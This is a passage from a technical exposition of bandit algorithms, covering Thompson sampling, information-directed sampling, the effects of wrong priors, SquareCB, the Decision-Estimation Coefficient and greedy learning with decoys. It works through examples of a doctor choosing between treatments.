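This is optimal because she decides before knowing the true rate. Under her uniform prior, a treatment that fails on its first patient is probably worse than 0.55. With her discount factor, the entire future also counts for only about as much as ten patients, so she calculates that abandoning a treatment that is better by 0.05 loses at most half a recovery. Someone who counts 10,000 patients equally would put the loss at about 500 recoveries. With a discount factor of 0.99, it takes three failures in a row at the start to make her abandon the treatment.

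Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, showed that in a broad class of discounted problems beliefs always converge, but not always to the truth. Rules other than Gittins's can fail for the same reason. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, consider any deterministic rule that chooses between a known action and an uncertain one and depends only on current beliefs. If the rule takes the known action once, beliefs stay the same, so it takes that action forever. If it never takes the known action, it incurs regret in every period when the uncertain one is worse. Either way, there is a prior under which its regret grows in proportion to T.

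However, Easley and Kiefer (1989), in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, proved that a decision-maker can learn everything the data can reveal by using a policy whose value is as close to the optimum as desired. In the doctor's case, with a discount factor of 0.9, all patients after the hundredth together count for less than 0.0003 of a recovery. She could follow the index rule for 100 patients, then switch to UCB1, which never stops exploring, and lose almost nothing in discounted recoveries.

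### Thompson sampling

The method that Thompson proposed in 1933 avoids both the heavy computation and the permanent mistakes by choosing at random. It takes each action with the posterior probability that this action is the best. With success-or-failure rewards, each round runs as follows:

1. For each action, draw a random success rate from its posterior, Beta(1 + s, 1 + f).
2. Take the action with the highest draw.
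3. Add 1 to that action's s after a success or to its f after a failure.

Suppose treatment A has cured 6 of 10 patients and treatment B 1 of 2. With uniform priors, the posteriors for their success rates are Beta(7, 5), with mean 0.583, and Beta(2, 2), with mean 0.5. In Thompson sampling, the doctor draws a success rate from each posterior and gives the next patient the treatment with the higher draw. If the draws are 0.55 for A and 0.62 for B, the patient gets B. B's draw is higher 38 per cent of the time because its success rate is still very uncertain after two patients. The chance that the following patient gets B rises to 54 per cent if this one recovers and falls to 23 per cent if not.

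The greedy rule gets stuck on the worse treatment when that treatment starts with one success and the better one starts with one failure. After the same start, Thompson sampling gives the next patient the better treatment with probability 1/6. This probability can become very small but never reaches zero, so the doctor eventually returns to a treatment that was only unlucky.

Russo and Van Roy's proof of a regret bound compares regret with information. Before the first round, the learner's uncertainty about which action is best, measured as entropy, is some number H, which is at most ln K. Each result is expected to reduce this uncertainty by some amount. Under Thompson sampling, in every round,

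(expected regret)² ≤ (K/2) × expected information about which action is best

So the learner can lose a lot in a round only if it also expects to learn a lot, and over all rounds it can't learn more than H. Total regret is largest if the learning spreads evenly, at H/T per round, which gives

average regret over the prior ≤ √(½ K H T)

For 10,000 rounds this is at most 83 with two actions and 339 with ten, half of Exp3's guarantee, although it holds only on average over the prior, while Exp3's holds for every sequence of rewards. A well-informed prior lowers the bound. If the doctor is already 90 per cent sure which of two treatments is better, H falls from 0.69 to 0.33 and the bound falls from 83 to 57. Thompson sampling also matches the Lai-Robbins lower bound for independent actions as T grows, whatever the true success rates.

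### How well Thompson sampling works

Thompson sampling was little used until 2011, when Olivier Chapelle and Lihong Li, then at Yahoo, published a set of experiments. In one, they used real data on visitors and advertisements but simulated the clicks with a fitted model, so they knew how every advertisement would have performed. With each method at its best setting, regret was 3.7 per cent for Thompson sampling, 4.1 per cent for an upper-confidence rule and 5.0 per cent for both epsilon-greedy and pure exploitation, compared with 32 per cent for random choice. The best version of Thompson sampling halved the posterior's standard deviation before sampling from it, so it explored less than the standard version.

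They also simulated delayed feedback. With immediate feedback, Thompson sampling had a regret of about 9,100 and a UCB rule about 24,100. When results arrived only every 1,000 rounds, their regrets rose to about 59,000 and 226,000. Unlike a deterministic rule, Thompson sampling draws a new sample for each choice in a batch, so it spreads the batch over the actions that still look plausible.

Villar and colleagues simulated a medical trial with 148 patients and two treatments that succeed with probabilities 0.3 and 0.5. They recorded recoveries and also statistical power, the chance that the trial ends with a significant difference between the treatments:

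| Rule | Average recoveries | Share on the better treatment | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 59.2 | 50% | 81% |
| Thompson sampling, tempered | 64.9 | 69% | 80% |
| UCB1 | 66.0 | 72% | 80% |
| Greedy, on posterior means | 67.8 | 78% | 23% |
| Gittins index | 70.2 | 86% | 36% |
| Whittle index | 70.7 | 88% | 28% |
| Better treatment for everyone | 74.0 | 100% | – |

The two index rules lead to the most recoveries, but they assign fewer than 20 patients to the worse treatment, too few to show convincingly that it is worse. The greedy rule's average looks respectable for such a short trial, but its results varied far more between runs than those of the other rules. The table understates how well ordinary Thompson sampling performs, because it reports the tempered version, which pulls the assignment probabilities towards equal shares, especially early on. Tempering suits a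 trial that has to end with a reliable comparison, but in other trials it means fewer patients recover.

### Information-directed sampling

As in the spam filter that pays for its labels, Thompson sampling and optimistic rules ignore actions whose only use is the information they give. Russo and Van Roy designed information-directed sampling to use such actions. In each round, it chooses the probabilities of the actions to minimise

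(expected regret)² / expected information about which action is best

The proof for Thompson sampling showed that this ratio is at most K/2. The new rule minimizes the ratio in every round, so the same regret bound applies. The ratio also depends on the feedback. If the learner sees the outcome of every action, the ratio is at most 1/2 for any K, which gives a regret bound of √(½ T ln K), the same as Hedge's guarantee.

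Suppose the doctor knows that one treatment succeeds with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.5, but not which is which. She can also use a patient's visit for a test that settles the question, but a patient who takes the test can't have either treatment. Testing loses 0.6 of a recovery. Treating loses 0.05 on average, but a single result says very little:

| Choice | Expected regret | Information (natural log units) | Ratio |
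|---|---|---|---|
| Give either treatment | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.49 |
| Test | 0.60 | 0.693 | 0.52 |
| Test with probability 0.076, otherwise treat | 0.09 | 0.057 | 0.15 |

The mixture beats both pure choices, so information-directed sampling tests each patient with a probability starting at about 8 per cent. Russo and Van Roy prove that it never needs to mix more than two actions. By a diffusion approximation, it loses about 1.2 recoveries over a long series of patients. Thompson sampling never tests, and it loses about 7 recoveries because it gives the worse treatment to about 68 patients before its posterior settles.

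Information-directed sampling also has a weakness in this example, because it doesn't take the horizon into account. With 10,000 patients to come, the doctor should test the first one and lose only 0.6. With ten left, she shouldn't test at all, because treating them at random loses only 0.5. Information-directed sampling starts with the same 8 per cent in both cases.

In another of Russo and Van Roy's examples, gathering information doesn't reduce the expected immediate reward. Restated in medical terms, exactly one of 1,024 ingredients works, and a tablet can contain any selection of them in equal parts. A tablet's benefit equals the fraction of it made up of the working ingredient. A tablet with a single ingredient has a 1 in 1,024 chance of a benefit of 1, and a tablet with half of the ingredients has an even chance of a benefit of 1/512, so both have an expected benefit of 1/1,024. Only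 a single-ingredient tablet can be the best one, so Thompson sampling and optimistic rules test the ingredients one by one, which takes hundreds of rounds on average. Information-directed sampling tests half of the remaining candidates in each round and identifies the working ingredient in ten rounds.

The rule counts only information about which action is best, and this restriction matters. For example, a shop that can display its whole range, and earns most when each customer finds a favourite, should display everything. Under a rule that counted any information about customers' tastes, the shop would hide some products to find out customers' second choices.

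Russo and Van Roy report that information-directed sampling also beat UCB rules and Thompson sampling in simulations of ordinary bandits, where no action serves only to provide information. However, it requires more computation than Thompson sampling, which needs only one draw per action. Information-directed sampling must estimate how much each action would reveal, which requires numerical integration even for Beta posteriors.

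### What a wrong prior does

The usual objection to all these methods is that the prior may be wrong. The amount of harm this causes depends on the method and the kind of error.

A discounting learner can be very sensitive to its prior. In the example with a standard treatment at 0.55 and a discount factor of 0.9, a doctor with a uniform prior tries the new treatment. A slightly more pessimistic doctor starts with a Beta(1, 2) prior, as if she had already seen one failure. Under that prior the new treatment's index is 0.500, so she never tries it and never collects the data that could correct her.

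Thompson sampling recovers from this kind of error, but slowly if the prior is overconfident. Suppose the standard treatment is known to succeed 50 per cent of the time and the new one actually succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The doctor's prior for the new one is Beta(40, 60), which carries as much weight as data from 100 patients with a 40 per cent success rate. At first she gives the new treatment to about one patient in 50. If the results stay close to their average, her estimate reaches 0.5 after about 100 patients have received it, and by then about 900 have received the standard treatment. About 90 more of those 900 would have recovered on the new one.

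A simple argument bounds the regret from using a wrong prior. Suppose the learner's prior gives every possible set of success rates at least 1/c times the probability that the right prior gives it. Regret is never negative, so its average under the right prior is at most c times its average under the learner's prior. If c is 10, Thompson sampling's bound of 83 for two treatments becomes 830. This bound is crude, but it shows why a vague prior, which wastes some trials, is safer than one that makes c enormous by giving almost no weight to the truth.

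The argument does not hold if the prior excludes the truth. A doctor who is certain that a new treatment succeeds at most 45 per cent of the time will never draw a rate above 0.5 for it, however well it works. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) show in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* that such a learner's behaviour can settle only on what they call a uniform Berk–Nash equilibrium. Roughly, this means that the learner's action is best according to those beliefs, among the ones it considers possible, that most closely fit the data from that action. The doctor is in such an equilibrium if she uses only the standard treatment, because nothing she sees contradicts her beliefs.

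Bayesian analysis can also give guarantees that don't depend on a particular prior. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019) prove that the lowest worst-case regret any learner can guarantee equals the regret of a Bayes-optimal learner facing the hardest possible prior. They use this to show that some algorithm keeps regret below √(2KT) against any adversary, which is about 447 for K = 10 actions and T = 10,000 rounds. However, the proof doesn't construct the algorithm, and it doesn't guarantee that Thompson sampling will perform well with a badly chosen prior. For success-or-failure rewards, the uniform prior is the safer default, since it excludes no success rate and a few dozen results outweigh it.

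## Contextual bandits: turning a supervised model into decisions

The bandit rules described so far look for the one action that is best on average. But the treatment that is best on average may be wrong for a particular patient, and a doctor usually knows something about each patient, such as age, history and symptoms. In a contextual bandit problem, the learner sees this kind of information, called the context, before it acts. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every context. As before, the learner sees only the reward of the action it took.

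Regret now compares the learner with the best policy instead of the best single action. Suppose half of the doctor's 10,000 patients are under 60. The first treatment succeeds for 80 per cent of the younger patients and 20 per cent of the older ones, and the second for 50 and 70 per cent. Averaged over all patients, the success rates are still 0.5 and 0.6. A doctor who gives everyone the second treatment expects 6,000 recoveries and has no regret by the earlier definition. Under the best policy, which gives the first treatment to the younger patients and the second to the older ones, she would expect 7,500, so her regret is now 1,500.

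With only two types of patient, the doctor could run a separate bandit algorithm for each. This stops working when contexts are detailed. Ten yes-or-no facts about each patient make 1,024 types, so 10,000 patients provide about ten of each. Foster and Rakhlin show that running UCB separately for M types, with K treatments and T patients, gives regret of order √(KMT), ignoring logarithms. With two treatments, √(KMT) is about 4,500 in this example, compared with 141 if all patients were alike.

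The doctor needs to apply what she learns from one patient to similar ones, which is what supervised learning does. She starts with a set of candidate models, such as linear formulas or neural networks, each of which predicts the mean reward of any action in any context. The theory usually assumes that one of the candidates is exactly right, which is called realizability. Under this assumption, the best possible guarantee for a general set of N models is of order √(KT ln N), however many contexts there are. With two treatments and a million candidate models, this is about 530.

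### LinUCB and where optimism fails

LinUCB extends the upper confidence bound to linear models. It describes each combination of context and action by a list φ of d numbers, called features, and assumes that the mean reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. In each round it estimates the weights by least squares, then takes the action with the highest value of

index = predicted reward + c × √(φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ)

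The matrix Σ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over all past rounds, so it measures how much data the learner has in each direction of the feature space. The constant c scales the bonus.

Suppose two features describe how far an illness affects a patient's lungs and heart. The doctor has given a treatment to 99 patients with features (1, 0) and three with features (0, 1), so Σ has 100 and 4 on its diagonal. The square root is 0.1 for another lung patient, 0.5 for another heart patient, and 0.40 for a patient with features (0.6, 0.8), a combination she has never treated. She can estimate this last patient's result from the other two groups, and most of the uncertainty comes from the heart feature. If the features only record which action the learner took, the square root becomes 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of past uses of that action, and LinUCB reduces to a version of UCB.

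LinUCB's regret is at most of order d√T, ignoring logarithms, and this bound doesn't depend on the number of contexts or actions. The proof relies on a linear model having only d independent directions to learn. Other sets of models can lack this property, and Foster and Rakhlin give an example in which optimism then does very badly.

Suppose there are 10,000 types of patient and two treatments. The good treatment always gives a reward of 1/2 and the bad one always gives 0. The doctor considers the true model and 10,000 others, one for each type. Each of the others matches the true model except on its own type, where it predicts 0 for the good treatment and 1 for the bad one. When a patient of a new type arrives, the doctor cannot yet rule out that type's model. If she is optimistic, she therefore acts as if the bad treatment will give a reward of 1 and tries it. If all 10,000 patients are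 of different types, she gives every one of them the bad treatment and gets a total reward of 0, while the best policy gets 5,000.

Each time, 10,000 of the 10,001 models predict that the treatment is bad, but an upper confidence bound depends only on the most favourable model still consistent with the data. A regression method that averages the models predicts a reward very close to 0 for the bad treatment from the start.

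### SquareCB

SquareCB, which Foster and Rakhlin introduced in *Beyond UCB* (2020), works from such a prediction and doesn't need confidence bounds. It combines any regression method with a formula that turns predicted rewards into probabilities. Each round has five steps:

1. Fit the regression model to all past contexts, actions and rewards, or update it with the latest result.
2. See the new context and predict the reward of each action.
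3. Find the action with the highest prediction, the favourite.
4. Give every other action a the probability 1/(K + γ × g(a)), where g(a) is its predicted reward's distance below the favourite's, and give the favourite the rest.
5. Draw an action from these probabilities, take it and record the reward.

The formula in step 4 is called inverse gap weighting. Naoki Abe and Philip Long proposed it for linear models in 1999, but later researchers largely forgot it. Foster and Rakhlin describe Abe and Long's work as essentially the first formulation of the contextual bandit problem.

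Suppose the model predicts success rates of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 for three treatments, and γ is 20:

| Predicted success rate | Distance below the favourite | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1/(3 + 2) = 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1/(3 + 6) = 0.11 |

SquareCB tries the third treatment about half as often as the second because its predicted recovery rate is lower, whereas epsilon-greedy would try both equally often. If the predictions are right, exploring an action lowers expected reward by g/(K + γg) per round, which is always less than 1/γ. Here, exploring the second treatment loses 0.02 expected recoveries per patient and exploring the third loses 0.033, both below the limit of 0.05.

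A larger γ means less exploration. With γ = 200, the same predictions give probabilities of about 0.94, 0.04 and 0.02. When γ is 0, all actions are equally likely.

In the example with 10,000 types of patient, a reasonable setting of γ is about 93. The doctor then tries the bad treatment on about 2 per cent of patients and loses about 103 in total reward, compared with 5,000 for the optimistic rule.

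### The regret bound

SquareCB's guarantee depends on how well the regression predicts. Let E be the total squared error, which adds up, over all rounds, the expected squared difference between the predicted and true mean reward of the action taken. The argument splits the expected regret of one round into three parts:

1. the predicted reward that the learner gives up by exploring;
2. the amount by which the model overrates the action taken;
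3. the amount by which the best action's true reward exceeds the favourite's predicted reward.

The first part is at most (K − 1)/γ, since each action other than the favourite contributes less than 1/γ. The second part involves only actions the learner takes, so the regression error bounds it directly.

The third part is the difficult one, because the learner may rarely take the best action. Suppose the model underrates the best action by e and places it g below the favourite. The third part is then e − g. If p is the probability of taking that action, its share of the expected squared error is pe². For any positive γ and p,

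e ≤ (γ/4) × pe² + 1/(γp)

Inverse gap weighting sets 1/p to K + γg, so the last term equals K/γ + g. Subtracting g leaves K/γ, and the gap has disappeared. An action's probability is very small only if its predicted gap is large, and in that case the model would have to be badly wrong for the action to be the best. (If the best action is the favourite itself, g is 0 and p is at least 1/K, so the same limit holds.)

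Adding the three parts, and summing over all rounds, gives

regret ≤ 2KT/γ + (γ/2) × E

The best choice is γ = 2√(KT/E), which makes the bound 2√(KTE). With three treatments, 10,000 patients and a total squared error of 3, γ is 200 and the bound is 600 lost recoveries. A total squared error of 3 over 10,000 patients means predictions are typically off by 0.017.

The learner sets γ from the regression method's guaranteed bound on E, because E itself is unknown in advance. For a finite set of N models, a suitable method keeps E of order ln N, which gives the optimal regret rate of √(KT ln N). For linear models with d features, E is of order d ln(T/d), so SquareCB's regret is of order √(KdT), ignoring logarithms. This is less than LinUCB's d√T if there are fewer actions than features.

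Epsilon-greedy can also use a regression model to estimate which action is best. Foster and Rakhlin prove that its regret is then at most of order (KE)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, this is about 970 in the example with three treatments, compared with 300 for √(KTE).

However, SquareCB's regret doesn't generally fall to a multiple of ln T when one action is clearly better than the rest, as UCB1's does in the ordinary bandit problem. Foster and Rakhlin prove that no algorithm can achieve regret of order ln T in this case for every set of models while keeping the dependence on the number of models logarithmic. For some sets, any algorithm with that logarithmic dependence has regret of order √T even when the best action is much better than the others.

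### What supervised learning supplies

The regression generalises from past patients to new ones. It can be any method that keeps its total squared error low, and it doesn't need its own exploration rule. But it can't supply data about actions the learner doesn't take.

Suppose the model predicts success rates of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, but the third treatment succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Under the greedy rule the doctor never uses it, so the model's error on the treatments she uses can stay at zero forever while she loses 0.3 recoveries per patient. With inverse gap weighting and γ = 20, she uses the third treatment on 11 per cent of patients. The wrong prediction then adds 0.11 × 0.6² = 0.04 to the expected squared error for each patient. A regression method that keeps its total error below 3 can make this wrong prediction for at most about 75 patients.

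The regression needs a stronger guarantee than in ordinary supervised learning, because the learner's choices depend on earlier results and the contexts may follow no fixed distribution. Foster and Rakhlin therefore require an online regression method, which predicts each reward before seeing it and keeps its total error low on any sequence of contexts. If contexts come from one unchanging population, a method for ordinary batches of data is enough. The learner then divides time into periods of doubling length. At the start of each period, it raises γ and refits the model using only the data from the previous period. This takes about 14 fits for 10,000 patients. David Simchi-Levi and Yunzong Xu proved that the regret is of the same order as with online regression, although the proof is much harder.

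The realizability assumption is harder to satisfy, since real rewards rarely follow any candidate model exactly. *Beyond UCB* shows that SquareCB gets worse only gradually as the models become less accurate. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021) gives the additional regret as ε√K × T, up to a constant, when even the best model is off by about ε. With three treatments and an ε of 0.01, this is about 170 over 10,000 patients. Because it grows in proportion to the number of patients, reducing it takes a better set of models rather than more data.

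The choice of regression loss can also matter more than the exploration rule. *Efficient First-Order Contextual Bandits* (2021) compares SquareCB with FastCB, which adjusts inverse gap weighting for problems where the best policy has a very low loss. FastCB with logistic loss, which suits outcomes between 0 and 1, did best overall. But most of its improvement over the original SquareCB came from replacing squared loss with logistic loss, not from changing the exploration rule.

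SquareCB's guarantee keeps the factor √K even with a good regression method, so it is too weak to be useful for a shop choosing among a million products. Zhu developed algorithms whose guarantees and computing time don't depend on the number of actions. One approach assumes that rewards are linear in known features of the actions. Another, for actions without such structure, compares the learner with a less demanding, smoothed benchmark. The experiments include datasets with millions of actions.

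### The Decision-Estimation Coefficient

SquareCB treats the actions as unrelated, but they are often related. When a doctor chooses a dose, for example, neighbouring doses have similar effects. Foster and Rakhlin extend the approach to such problems and call the extension Estimation-to-Decisions. A regression method still supplies the predictions, but the learner sets the probability of each action by solving an optimisation problem that takes the whole set of models into account.

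The solution has a value, the Decision-Estimation Coefficient, or DEC. For a prediction f̂ and a set of models F it is

DEC = min over p, max over f in F, of the expected value of [ regret of a under f − γ × (f(a) − f̂(a))² ]

where the learner draws action a from the probabilities p. The learner chooses p, and then an opponent chooses the model f that is worst for it. The squared difference measures how much the reward of a would reveal about the error in the prediction. A choice of p is good if, under every possible model, the learner either loses little or finds out that its prediction is wrong.

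Suppose two treatments each have a predicted success rate of 0.5, and γ is 5. The learner's best strategy is to choose each with probability 1/2. If the true rates are 0.6 and 0.4, it loses 0.1 recoveries per patient on average. Subtracting the information term, 5 × 0.1² = 0.05, leaves 0.05. Rates of 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.0375, because the learner loses less. Rates of 0.7 and 0.3 give zero, because the error would show up quickly. The worst case is 0.6 and 0.4, so the DEC is 0.05.

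For K unrelated actions the DEC is (K − 1)/(4γ), and a version of inverse gap weighting with a slightly different normalisation is the exact solution. In general, Estimation-to-Decisions guarantees

regret ≤ DEC × T + γ × E

so a small DEC is sufficient for low regret, provided the learner can also estimate rewards well.

The decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) depends heavily on how the actions are related. Suppose one of 10,000 treatments always works and the others work half the time. There are 10,000 possible models, one for each treatment that could be the best, and the logarithm of 10,000 is only 9.2. But trying one treatment reveals almost nothing about the rest, so any method has regret of order 10,000 over the first 10,000 patients. A small set of models is therefore enough for generalising across contexts but not across actions.

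The second example has 1,024 treatments and ten tests. Each test reveals, with some noise, one binary digit of the best treatment's number, but gives a lower reward than any treatment. Optimistic rules and Thompson sampling again do not use such purely informative actions, so their regret is of order √(1,024 × T), or about 3,200 for T = 10,000 patients. A learner that repeats each test until it is fairly sure of the digit, then commits to the treatment those digits identify, has regret that grows only with the number of tests, apart from a small logarithmic factor. The DEC is likewise of order 10/γ with the tests and 1,024/γ without them.

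Information-directed sampling minimises a Bayesian ratio related to the DEC. The DEC needs no prior because it is defined by the worst model in the set.

### Necessary exploration

The DEC also leads to a lower bound, for which Foster and Rakhlin replace the penalty for information with a fixed budget. The constrained DEC is the most the learner can lose per round under a model that its choices barely distinguish from a reference model. The learner sets the probabilities of those choices to minimize this loss. The budget limits the average squared distance between the two models' outcomes to order 1/T, so even T rounds aren't enough to tell them apart reliably.

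If this loss is high for every choice of probabilities, no algorithm can do well, by the same argument that gave the worst-case bound for ordinary bandits. Foster and Rakhlin prove that every algorithm's worst-case regret is at least of order T times the constrained DEC, apart from terms of order √T. This result recovers the √(KT) bound for unrelated actions, and for related actions it replaces the search for a suitable pair of hard problems with a single calculation.

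A version of Estimation-to-Decisions based on the constrained DEC nearly matches this limit. For N models, its upper bound uses a budget larger by a factor of ln N and adds a term for estimation. Foster and Rakhlin conclude that any remaining loss comes from estimation, not from exploration. No general theory yet closes this gap for every set of models.

The regret bound from the penalty version can be too pessimistic. In one of Foster and Rakhlin's examples, an action occasionally reveals which of the others is best. The penalty version gives a bound of order T^(3/4), while the constrained version gives √T, ignoring logarithms. For 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000 and √T is 100.

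### Problems with many steps

If the doctor treats the same patient over many visits, each treatment changes the condition she sees at the next visit. This is reinforcement learning. Having the right model among the candidates is no longer enough to guarantee fast learning. Suppose a patient has 20 visits with two possible treatments at each, and only one of the 1,048,576 sequences leads to a cure. If the other sequences give no clue to which one works, the doctor has to try about half a million on average, although the natural logarithm of the number of models is only about 14.

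Positive results therefore need further assumptions. One is a low Bellman rank d, which means that there are at most d independent ways for a new policy to reach situations that expose errors in the learner's estimates. For problems with H steps, Foster and Rakhlin report that the DEC is then at most of order H²d/γ, which leads to regret of order H√(dT ln N). But N is the number of complete models of how the patient's condition changes, which can be enormous. Methods that learn only the long-run value of each action avoid this dependence on N, but the best regret bound obtained for them through the DEC so far is of order T^(3/4).

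Computation is another obstacle. SquareCB needs one call to the regression method per round and a little arithmetic for each action, while the general method has to solve a min-max problem. Some problems with many steps can be learned from a reasonable amount of data, but under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can learn them. Foster and Rakhlin acknowledge that exploration algorithms with guarantees for reinforcement learning have not entered practice in any robust form. They suggest that learning from scratch, with only a set of models as prior knowledge, may be too hard.

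Exploration can also start from a pre-trained model. A language model already contains a great deal of information about a task before reinforcement learning adapts it, so it serves as the set of candidate models, though nobody can write that information down as a list. Foster and Rakhlin describe the theory of exploration from a pre-trained model as largely undeveloped. They treat most current language-model training as a simple case, with a single decision per prompt, and expect exploration to matter more in longer tasks such as robotics and scientific discovery.

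### Contextual bandits in use

The best-known early test of a contextual bandit was on Yahoo's front page. In *A contextual-bandit approach to personalized news article recommendation* (2010), Lihong Li, Wei Chu and colleagues used an algorithm called LinUCB to choose which news story to feature for each visitor. The context described the visitor and the available stories, and a click counted as a reward of 1. They tested it on a log of more than 33 million visits where Yahoo had picked the story at random, counting only the visits where LinUCB would have picked the same story. LinUCB earned 12.5 per cent more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored the context, and its advantage was larger when data were scarce.

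Since both algorithms explored, that comparison measures the value of using the context more than the value of exploring. It also used recorded visits, so it doesn't show how visitors would have reacted to a live system over time.

In 2020, Foster and Rakhlin wrote that, to their knowledge, no general-purpose algorithm with provably optimal regret had been deployed at large scale. Their later monograph names several companies that use SquareCB or inverse gap weighting. Examples include Uber, whose engineers described a system for personalising customer messages in 2025; Expedia, whose engineers described a self-service platform for contextual bandits in 2023; and the payments company Adyen. SquareCB is also part of Meta's Pearl library and of Vowpal Wabbit, the software behind Microsoft's Azure Personalizer service.

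These deployments show that the method is practical with ordinary regression models and large numbers of users, but not how its reward compares with that of a simpler rule, which would take a trial that randomly assigns users to different exploration rules. Laboratory comparisons usually use labeled datasets and reveal only the label for the chosen action. *Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used more than 500 such datasets, following a benchmark by Alberto Bietti and colleagues, to test AdaCB, a refinement of SquareCB. AdaCB uses confidence bounds from the data to rule out actions for the present context, then applies inverse gap weighting to the rest, so it doesn't keep exploring treatments that are clearly wrong for the patient.

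## When a learner can do without deliberate exploration

The greedy rule can permanently abandon the best action after a few unlucky results. In some problems this can't happen, because the results of a poor action show that another must be better. In others, the cases vary so much that the rule tries every action anyway.

### The case against exploring

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives three reasons to avoid exploration. It burdens the present user for the benefit of later ones. It makes a system more complicated to build, so engineers and managers have to be persuaded that it is worthwhile. And it may be impossible when users choose for themselves. A shopping site, for example, can't force anyone to buy and review a new product. If each customer reads the existing reviews and buys whatever looks best, the customers together follow the greedy rule.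 When the options are unrelated, such a process typically has some chance of never finding the best one, according to *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026).

The burden that exploration places on present users is hardest to justify when the stakes are high. Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) give the example of parole in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit*, where exploring would mean releasing prisoners whom the algorithm rates as likely to commit violent crimes. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) point out in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* that one badly chosen advertisement can lose a customer permanently.

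But a learner that never explores can also treat people unfairly. A lender that wrongly rates a group of applicants as bad risks will refuse them all, and so never learn that they would have repaid. Kannan and colleagues cite researchers who attribute unfair predictive policing to the same mechanism, because the algorithm learns about crime mainly in the places where it sends officers.

### Self-identifiability and decoys

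Slivkins and colleagues study a learner that knows something about how the actions are related, and work out when the greedy rule succeeds. The learner starts with a finite set of candidate reward functions, one of which is true. Each candidate gives a mean reward for every action. In each round, the greedy rule finds the candidate that fits the data best by least squares, then takes the action that is best under that candidate.

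Two definitions decide the outcome:

- A poor action is self-identifiable if its true mean is enough to show that it is poor. In other words, it is not the best action under any candidate that gives it that mean. A problem is self-identifiable if all its poor actions are.
- A decoy is a candidate under which a poor action has its true mean and is nevertheless the best action.

A problem is therefore self-identifiable exactly when it has no decoy.

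The doctor's problem has no decoy if she knows that the success rates of her two treatments add up to 1.1, even if she doesn't know which is better. Suppose the true rates are 0.5 and 0.6. If she gives everyone the worse treatment, its observed success rate approaches 0.5, and she can infer that the other treatment's rate is 0.6. In a decoy, the treatment she is giving would succeed half the time and still be the better one, but the known sum rules that out.

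The greedy rule does well here because every result from one treatment is also evidence about the other, so the doctor learns equally fast whichever she uses. By a normal approximation, she gives the worse treatment to about 50 patients and loses about 5 recoveries, however many patients she treats. If she did not know the sum, she would lose at least 200 recoveries over 10,000 patients by following the greedy rule.

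Knowing how actions are related doesn't always help. Suppose a doctor is choosing a dose between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.1. She knows that the average benefit falls off with the square of the distance from the best dose, but she doesn't know the best dose or how large its benefit is. The true best dose is 0.5, with a benefit of 0.80. One of the other candidates puts the best dose at 0.2, with a benefit of 0.71:

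| Dose | True average benefit | Benefit under the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.46 |

If early results happen to favour the decoy, the doctor gives a dose of 0.2 and sees an average benefit of 0.71, as she expected. Treating more patients at that dose won't reveal her mistake, because both candidates predict the same result there. Only her few results from other doses could distinguish the candidates, and those were misleading. She loses an average of 0.09 in benefit per patient, or about 900 over 10,000 patients.

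Slivkins and colleagues find decoys in almost every instance of several standard problems, including those where the mean reward is a linear, quadratic or other polynomial function of the action. They also find decoys where the learner knows only that similar actions have similar rewards. A shop that learns a demand curve greedily can likewise get stuck at what Bastani and colleagues call an "uninformative price".

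### Why decoys decide the outcome

Suppose there is no decoy and the learner keeps taking a poor action. The action's average reward becomes so accurate that any candidate with the wrong mean for that action fits the data worse than the truth does. The best-fitting candidate must then have the right mean for it. Without a decoy, the action isn't the best one under any such candidate, so the greedy rule stops taking it. Slivkins and colleagues prove that regret grows no faster than a multiple of ln T, whatever data the learner starts with.

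If there is a decoy, the first trials of the other actions can give results close to what the decoy predicts, and the observed average of the decoy's best action can stay close to its true mean from then on. The decoy then always fits best, and the learner keeps choosing that action. The two events are independent because they involve different actions, and each has positive probability, so they occur together with positive probability. Expected regret is therefore proportional to T, at least when the learner starts with one trial of each action.

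When no decoy exists, the greedy rule's success owes little to the rule itself. Slivkins and colleagues show that regret also grows more slowly than T for any method that avoids an action once it knows the action's mean and can tell that the action is poor. Such an action would neither earn the most nor teach the learner anything. For example, a stubborn doctor might stay with the worse treatment until she was nearly certain that it succeeded less than 55 per cent of the time. Because she knows that the two treatments' success rates sum to 1.1, she too would eventually switch for good.

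The complete result requires finite sets of actions and candidates. For infinite sets of candidates, Slivkins and colleagues prove a partial version. The greedy rule succeeds if knowing a poor action's mean to within some ε is enough to show that the action is poor, and it can fail if there is a decoy whose near neighbours are all candidates too. Some problems satisfy neither condition.

### Rare failures and short horizons

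A decoy makes regret grow in proportion to T, but the constant of proportionality may be tiny. The proof gives only a very small lower bound on the chance of failure. With two actions whose possible means are multiples of 0.1, the bound is e^(−200c) for some positive constant c. The actual chance can be much higher, and is at least 20 per cent for success rates of 0.5 and 0.6. But a designer can also deliberately make the chance of failure small.

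Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, do this by adding imaginary results to each action's record. After one trial of each action, the learner always takes the action with the highest score

(successes + α) / (trials + β)

where α and β are fixed numbers. With α = 7 and β = 0, each treatment starts with seven extra successes, so the doctor needs much more evidence before she abandons one. The extra successes matter less as trials accumulate. This is optimism at the start of the run, so the rule does explore in effect, but it can still settle on the worse treatment permanently.

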